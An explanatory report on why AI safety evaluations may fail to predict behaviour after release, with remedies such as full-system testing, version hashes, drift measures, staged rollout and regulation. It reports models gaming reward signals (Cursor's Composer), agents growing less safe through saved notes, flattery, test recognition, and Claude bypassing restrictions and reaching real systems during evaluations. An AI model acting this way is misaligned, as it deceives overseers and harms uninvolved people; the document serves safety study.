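Far more people look for weaknesses after release than before it, and they have more time. Even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. In OpenAI's tests of hostile instructions hidden in outside text, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, Astra would have an 81% chance of resisting 100 in a row, but only a 12% chance of resisting 1,000. An attacker who succeeds once can also publish the method for others to copy.

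But most customers aren't attackers. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the overall misbehaviour rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points even if every attack succeeds. Testers search for weaknesses too. In one of OpenAI's tests, attackers make many attempts, and Astra passes only if it resists all of them. OpenAI also checks that attacks from earlier rounds no longer work, and its production system has filters that these tests leave out. Attackers are therefore a strong reason to expect that somebody will get worse behaviour out of a system than testers did, but a weak reason to expect the average conversation to be worse.

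### Systems that learn in use

Most language models learn nothing from their conversations until the developer trains a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests, after which its weights keep changing as it learns from users for six months. Security researchers' legitimate questions could teach it how to attack software. Many users who push back against a refusal have good reasons, so the assistant could learn to give way to anyone who pushes back. It might also learn what tests look like and become more cautious in them. All of this could happen without an attacker, and the test results would eventually describe an outdated version of the assistant. The article says that such learning had not reached the leading models at scale.

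The coding company Cursor has done something similar with its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company, describes collecting users' reactions, adjusting the weights and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass the company's tests, so the weights don't change between test and release. But at that pace there could be 1,750 versions a year, and with so many release decisions, some harmful changes are likely to pass by luck.

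Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid a penalty by producing a broken call on a task it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and fixed both problems. Overall, learning made the product slightly better. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%, and edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%. Whether behaviour improves or worsens depends on what the company rewards, and a company that rewards a model only for pleasing users may end up with the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o.

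An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed, if it saves notes on earlier tasks and reads them before later ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise what it had learned from three rounds of programming tasks. With these notes, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before. The share of requests that produced such code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

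*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven models tested behaved less safely when using notes they had taken on earlier tasks, even though those tasks were all harmless. In a test with harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the increase came from the notes' content, not their length. Notes on harmless tasks explain how to get things done and contain no examples of when to refuse. Adding notes about refusals reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then also refused more harmless requests.

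These experiments are good evidence for the fourth premise, because the change came from ordinary work and went the same way in every model. But they measure responses to harmful requests, which few customers make. Shao and colleagues also give an example closer to the furniture shop: a service agent whose records link refunds to good ratings starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. A shop that tested its assistant with an empty memory would have missed this behaviour.

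### Reasons to expect better behaviour

Developers often choose test questions because they are hard, which makes a system look worse than it will be with ordinary customers, as Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.4. This selection effect is the opposite of the one from choosing a system that got lucky on its tests. OpenAI expected its older models to do worse than Astra on its jailbreak tests because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Such a test exaggerates how often the older models fail, and can make a new model look better than them even if it has just as many weaknesses elsewhere. To guard against one version of this problem, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in Astra's training.

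Companies also fix faults after release. OpenAI continues to measure its main safety categories in use and adjusts its safeguards, and with Astra it began monitoring outside customers' tool use for misaligned behaviour. But companies can fix only the faults that somebody notices. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that the figures operators usually collect, such as clicks, response times and completed tasks, show whether a system serves the operator's goals but not whether users can check its answers. A furniture shop that watches only its sales could miss months of bad advice about fixing bookcases. Fixes also come too late for the first customers, so they improve a system's average behaviour over its lifetime more than its behaviour in the first week.

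Operators can also add protections that were not part of the developer's tests. These protections help as long as they cover the harm in question and staff keep reading what they approve.

### Why a hard test can miss a disaster

A stress test can greatly overstate the ordinary failure rate and still miss the most serious failure. Suppose 0.1% of the furniture shop's conversations are hard and the rest are ordinary. The assistant gives a wrong refund in 10% of the hard ones and 0.01% of the ordinary ones. A test made up entirely of hard conversations gives a failure rate of 10%, but the rate in use is

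0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 10% ≈ 0.02%,

which is 500 times lower.

Now suppose one customer in a million uploads an unusual kind of file, and half of these files cause the assistant to delete the shop's order records. No tester thought to try one. Over 10 million conversations, the assistant will make about 2,000 wrong refunds and five deletions. At $100 per wrong refund and $1 million per deletion, the refunds cost $200,000 and the deletions $5 million. Adding angrier customers to the test wouldn't help, because the file isn't a harder version of the refund problem. Sampling real conversations wouldn't help much either, since a sample of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including such a file.

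Whether to expect worse behaviour after release depends on what the test was meant to measure. If it was meant to estimate how often bad behaviour occurs in ordinary use, luck in the test scores and unforeseen conditions are good reasons to expect a somewhat higher rate after release. If the developer chose the hardest cases, the rate in ordinary use will probably be much lower than in the test. If the aim was to find the worst thing an attacker could get the system to do, the result is only a minimum, because attackers may find something worse.

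### How far the electronics comparison holds

Military electronics provide some of the clearest cases of systems that passed their tests and then failed much more often in service. The first premise, that a test result holds only for the equipment and conditions tested, applies to radios as much as to chatbots.

Both kinds of test also differ from real use in similar ways. The Army's developmental tests relied on highly trained operators, scripts and simulated functions, much as AI developers often use expert testers, prepared prompts and simulated tools. A contractor wants the order and an AI company wants to release its model, so neither has much to gain from making its own test harder to pass.

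Tests of an Army vehicle with a turret show how much these differences can matter. According to the National Research Council, the vehicle stood still during developmental testing, ran on power from the base and was operated by the contractor's technicians. The turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate in that testing. Reweighting the results to match the planned missions raised this share to 23.9%. In the operational test, where soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, the share was 60.4%. Reweighting explained less than a third of the increase, probably because a stationary vehicle can't reveal faults that only driving causes. An AI developer who reweights test conversations will likewise miss failures that occur only in situations the tests left out.

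The causes of failure are less similar. Electronic parts wear out and corrode, while a model's weights don't change with use, even if the filters and software around them go out of date.

Copies of a model are also identical, so they can all fail together. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 0.1% chance of receiving a faulty product. If the faults are independent, like badly soldered joints, about one shop will have a faulty product, and there is almost no chance that more than ten will. If all the shops use the same model, there is a 99.9% chance that none has the fault and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is the same in both cases, so a ratio of average failure rates wouldn't show the difference. However, one test can find a shared fault, and one fix can remove it everywhere. Military equipment can also have shared faults, as the Patriot's clock error showed, so AI systems differ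 from it in degree.

AI systems also change much faster. The Air Force compared its laboratory results with 12 months of service records, a period in which Cursor could replace Composer more than 1,000 times. But a popular chatbot produces enough conversations within days for a useful comparison.

A model may recognise a test and behave differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test software. The institute's researchers took tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them in the test software. If a task itself makes the model suspect a test, it would probably do so in real use too, so the result should still apply there. The result may not apply if the model's suspicion comes from the test software.

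The comparison is weakest at the fourth premise. The older electronics tests were gentler than service because they left out combined stresses and rushed maintenance, while AI safety tests are often harsher than ordinary use. The electronics record is good evidence that gentle tests overstate reliability, but not that tests in general do. Its practical lessons still apply to AI. Test results come closer to results in use when the tests involve typical users, complete systems and realistic tasks, and two failure rates are comparable only if both count the same failures.

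The ratios themselves don't carry over to chatbots. They varied widely even within a single type of test and are based on operating hours, which have no obvious equivalent for a chatbot. Multiplying GPT-5.4's 21% failure rate on hard prompts about harassment by eight, the average ratio for the older avionics tests, would give an impossible rate of 168%. Even for military equipment, the Army analyst Paul Ellner suggested estimating the gap from the history of different types of systems, not applying one figure to all of them. The National Research Council says that only comparisons with field performance can show whether such estimates work.

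## Keeping test results valid after release

The right remedy for a misleading test result depends on why it is misleading. Testing the complete system, for example, doesn't show how it will behave after next week's update, so an operator needs several of the following measures. Most of them take staff time or delay changes.

### Testing the complete system

An operator can close most of the gap between the tested and deployed configurations by testing the system its customers will use, with the prompt, documents, tools, filters and human checks in place. The National Research Council recommends that the Pentagon do much the same with military equipment, running the full system in conditions like those of real use near the end of developmental testing. It also wants the Pentagon to justify any decision to move a system to operational tests when it has missed its required reliability. The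 Air Force's avionics experiments support realistic testing, because laboratory results came much closer to those in service when the tests used realistic missions.

Parts that work well separately can still fail together. In *RADE*, a conceptual paper on how to judge deployed language models, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) give the example of a router that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. The router may choose well on average and still send the most dangerous requests to the cheap model. They recommend drawing test requests from real use and adding attacks, unusual requests and requests where a mistake would be serious. They also warn that a system can meet its safety limit on average while failing one group of users much more often, so the shop would want separate results for customers who write in Polish. The paper reports no experiments.

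The cost of testing grows with the number of configurations. If the shop's assistant can run on two models with three filter settings and four sets of tools, it has 24 configurations. Testing each on 3,000 conversations takes 72,000 conversations, and grading them at one minute each would take a person 1,200 hours. An AI grader is much cheaper, but its mistakes add to the test error. The shop can also save money by dropping configurations it doesn't need.

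Tests without safeguards are still useful because they show what a model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. Cybersecurity evaluations normally run this way, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### Version identifiers

An operator also needs to know whether the system now in use is the one it tested. A version identifier can show this if it covers every part of the configuration. The shop can make one with a *hash function*, which turns a file into a short string that almost certainly changes if even one character of the file does. The shop would hash its system prompt, documents, tool descriptions and filter settings separately, add the model's version number, and store the results with every test and reply. When a customer complains, staff can see whether the reply came from a tested configuration and, if not, which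 part had changed.

This takes the shop almost no work for the parts it controls. But it can't hash weights or server software it never sees, so it depends on the developer for those. None of the 13 providers in the ICML audit documented a complete link between tests and the running system. The model's name and version aren't enough, because Anthropic's faults in August 2025 came from its servers while the weights stayed the same. A developer that adjusts its servers several times a day would also need to decide which adjustments need a new identifier. It may not want to announce changes to its filters either, since attackers could learn from the announcements.

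The evidence that identifiers prevent harm is indirect. A record of the full configuration would have shown xAI's staff that the old instructions had returned to Grok, but they would still have had to work out that those instructions were causing the problem. Customers have to trust that a developer reports its identifiers accurately, unless an outside auditor can check them.

### Deciding when to test again

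An identifier shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. The operator needs a rule for deciding that, preferably one it wrote before anybody was in a hurry to release an update. The National Research Council recommends that once a system is in production, outside experts review any substantial change to its suppliers, manufacture, operation or maintenance before it is made. The Pentagon would then approve the change only if someone certified that it wouldn't substantially harm reliability, or signed a formal waiver explaining why it should go ahead anyway.

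The furniture shop could use a simpler rule:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or more fine-tuning | All of them |
| New tool, or wider powers for an existing one | Complete tasks that use the tool, and hostile instructions hidden in outside text |
| Edited system prompt | A fixed set of messages, plus new ones about the subject of the edit |
| New documents | Harmful questions that the documents could help answer |
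| New filter or filter setting | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that the filter might block |
| No known change for a month | The fixed set, in case the developer has changed something |

The rule is based on the type of change because a change's size is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A single line in Claude Code's prompt and a small set of insecure code used to train GPT-4o both did more damage than their size would suggest.

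Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. Only a fixed set allows an exact comparison between versions, while a fresh set can show whether repeated editing has inflated the score on the fixed one.

Retesting delays useful fixes, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies. The shop might let staff install an urgent fix immediately but require them to finish the tests within three days. Without a deadline, exceptions can become routine, as NASA's waivers for the shuttle's O-rings did.

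### A drift statistic

A fixed set also gives the shop a quick measure of how much an update has changed. Abbas and colleagues define the drift between version t and the next one as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where x is a request and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses, such as answering or asking a person to take over. In practice, D is the share of the fixed requests whose outcome type changes.

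Suppose the shop sends a fixed set of 1,000 messages to both the old and new versions of its assistant. Each row of this invented table covers the messages that the old version handled in one particular way, and shows how the new version handled them.

| Old version | New: answer | New: pass to staff | New: refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 680 | 14 | 6 | 700 |
| Pass to staff | 22 | 166 | 12 | 200 |
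| Refund | 3 | 5 | 92 | 100 |
| Total | 705 | 185 | 110 | 1,000 |

The outcome changed for 14 + 6 + 22 + 12 + 3 + 5 = 62 messages, so D is 6.2%. Eighteen messages led to a refund only with the new version, and eight only with the old one. Someone who compared only the totals would see just the net increase of ten refunds. Staff can read these 26 messages in a few minutes and decide whether the customers were owed the money.

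Some of the 62 changes may be due to chance, because a model's output is partly random. The shop can estimate how many by running the old version twice on the same messages. If the two runs differ on 15 messages, most of the 62 changes probably come from the update.

D is easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. As Abbas and colleagues point out, it also misses changes in the content of an answer. If the old version correctly promised delivery on Tuesday and the new one promises Thursday, both have answered, and D stays the same. D also doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, or problems with messages that aren't in the set. A kind of message that occurs once in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing among 1,000 randomly chosen messages.

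Small changes can also add up. If each of 12 updates changes 1% of the outcomes, as many as 12% may differ from those in the original test, even though no single update looks alarming. The shop should therefore compare each new version with the one it first tested as well as with the previous one.

### Tests built from real incidents

Test sets leave out failures that nobody has thought of, but a developer can at least test for these failures after they first occur. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with its model for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access after a limited group of staff ran into failures that its tests had missed.

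The company turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

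OpenAI says that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures. Replays are imperfect because the model may not attempt the same action again. A small set of incidents also provides little evidence. If the shop replayed 20 incidents and its new safeguards stopped all of them, the safeguards could still miss up to 14% of similar incidents, at 95% confidence. A developer that trains a model on past incidents should keep some out of training, or it won't know whether the model has learned anything beyond those cases.

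### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people an unexpected failure can harm and lets the developer or operator measure behaviour with real users before removing safeguards. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, the state began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added pilots for prescription refills and pelvic-floor therapy care plans at about the same time.

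*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review for the acne treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample.

The first stage protects patients and also measures the AI's error rate, because each prescription that a doctor changes is a mistake the AI would otherwise have made. If doctors find no serious errors in 100 patients, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. If they find none in 500, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits assume that doctors notice every error. They also cover only what a doctor can see at the time of the review, so even a review of 500 patients could miss a side effect that takes months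 to appear.

The weekly sample will find common errors much sooner than rare ones. Suppose doctors check 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong. Each week's sample has an 18% chance of including a wrong one, and it takes about 12 weeks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the AI issues 500 prescriptions a week, it will have made about 60 mistakes by then. Restricting it to acne creams and similar treatments limits how much damage those mistakes can do.

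The pilot is too new to show how well staged release works. Staged release can also fail if the developer measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group.

An operator must also decide when to stop reviewing everything. Let p be the chance that the assistant proposes a bad refund, c the share of bad refunds that reviewers catch, L the loss from each one, and v the cost of a review. Reviewing every refund is worth the money as long as

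p × c × L > v.

If 5% of proposed refunds are bad, staff catch 90% of the bad ones, and each bad refund costs $100, a review saves $4.50 on average. If a review costs $2, the shop should keep checking every refund. If the share of bad refunds falls to 1%, a review saves only $0.90, and checking a sample makes more sense. Abbas and colleagues use a cost formula that includes the same terms, but only for harms that have a defensible price. For other harms, such as severe clinical errors, they set a fixed limit on how often the harm may occur, and no saving can justify exceeding it.

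### Tracking systems in service

Some faults get through tests and staged releases and appear only in general use, so the National Research Council wants the US armed forces to track every system in service. It recommends giving contractors the reliability data and requiring them to record and analyse all failures, no matter who made the repair.

Tracking an AI system's failures after release is the only remedy that directly measures the use-to-test ratio. It can reveal an effect of fine-tuning, an update, careless staff or new kinds of customers before anyone knows the cause. But the operator must count failures the same way as in the tests. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate the problem with COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than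 white ones. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another definition, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. Both sides had evidence, but they had never agreed on what the tool was supposed to achieve.

Vadlamani and colleagues think safety is even harder to define in a measurable way. They describe six areas to monitor from a report by NIST, the US standards agency: whether the system works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is safe and secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. A small shop can't measure all of these, but it can count a few specific failures.

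If the shop estimated from its tests that one bad refund occurs per 1,000 conversations, a monthly sample of 3,000 should contain about three. The shop could investigate whenever it finds seven or more. Chance alone would produce that many in about 3% of months. If the true rate tripled, the shop would have a 79% chance of finding enough to investigate in the first month.

The main drawbacks of checking a system after release are that it takes graders' time and reduces customers' privacy. Rules that protect privacy also limit what an operator can check, as Anthropic's engineers found during the server faults of 2025. Outside auditors usually see even less than a company's own staff.

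### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires some of these measures for *high-risk* systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. It places most duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The Act calls an operator a *deployer*.

| Who | Main duties after release |
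|---|---|
| Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; assess the system again after a substantial modification |
| Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions; have trained people oversee the system; monitor it, and stop using it and report the problem if it may be dangerous; keep its logs for at least six months |
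| Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system | Take on the provider's duties |

A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A recruitment company that retrains its system every month as described in that assessment doesn't need a new assessment, but it probably does if it starts using the system to decide whom to dismiss.

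These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems with high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to old systems, even changes that would make them safer. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

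The furniture shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk. If the shop fine-tunes a general-purpose model, it is also unlikely to take on the duties of that model's provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that it would do so only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. That threshold is a poor measure of safety, since researchers have weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of that amount.

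In the United States, a company that has cleared a medical device through the 510(k) route generally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for companies that want to retrain their AI regularly. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it for a new camera and release the update only if it still finds 90% of cases in a fixed set of images. Once the plan is approved, the company can make that change without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

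This kind of plan has an advantage over an ordinary retest because the company commits to a pass mark before it sees the results. But the plan covers only foreseen changes, and it is unclear whether devices with such plans fail less often.

Aviation is much stricter. US rules treat a design change as *minor* only if it has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, handling or anything else that affects whether it is safe to fly. Every other change is *major* and needs approval. An airline fitting Wi-Fi antennas to its planes usually has to use a design that the aviation authority has approved for that type of aircraft. By contrast, the furniture shop can connect its assistant to a payment system in an afternoon without approval from anyone.

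Approval also depends on accurate information. In 2019, the *Seattle Times* reported that Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX listed 0.6 degrees as the most that new flight-control software could move the aircraft's horizontal tail at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but left the old figure in the analysis, and the regulator approved the aircraft partly based on that outdated analysis. Two crashes involving the software later killed 346 people.

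Aviation's approach would be far too slow for every change to an AI system, because some changes fix urgent faults. It makes more sense for changes that give a system new powers, such as moving money or prescribing drugs.

### Realistic tests and safe tests

A test that closely resembles real use can cause real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

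The UK AI Security Institute had already made a similar change. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute used to allow internet access in its cybersecurity tests by default. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

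These changes protect people who never agreed to take part in a test, but they also make the tests less like real use. An offline copy of a website may lack the login pages, broken forms and paywalls that led Claude to misbehave. A model may also recognise a test more easily if many of the links don't work. The live test results can't be used to estimate how released products behave either, because the institute had switched off the safeguards Anthropic includes with its general-release models.

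Restrictions can also fail. In four earlier incidents, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no others as serious.

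Developers can keep some of a test's realism without giving the model free internet access. They can have another model imitate the responses of websites and tools, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulations, although the imitation may be wrong in ways that matter. They can also stop dangerous actions as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The developer still learns of the attempt, but not what the model would have done next.

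For actions that could harm strangers, it seems best to test offline first and then allow a small number of closely monitored uses with every safeguard on. The furniture shop's assistant is easier to test, because many payment systems have a test mode in which it can issue refunds without moving any money.
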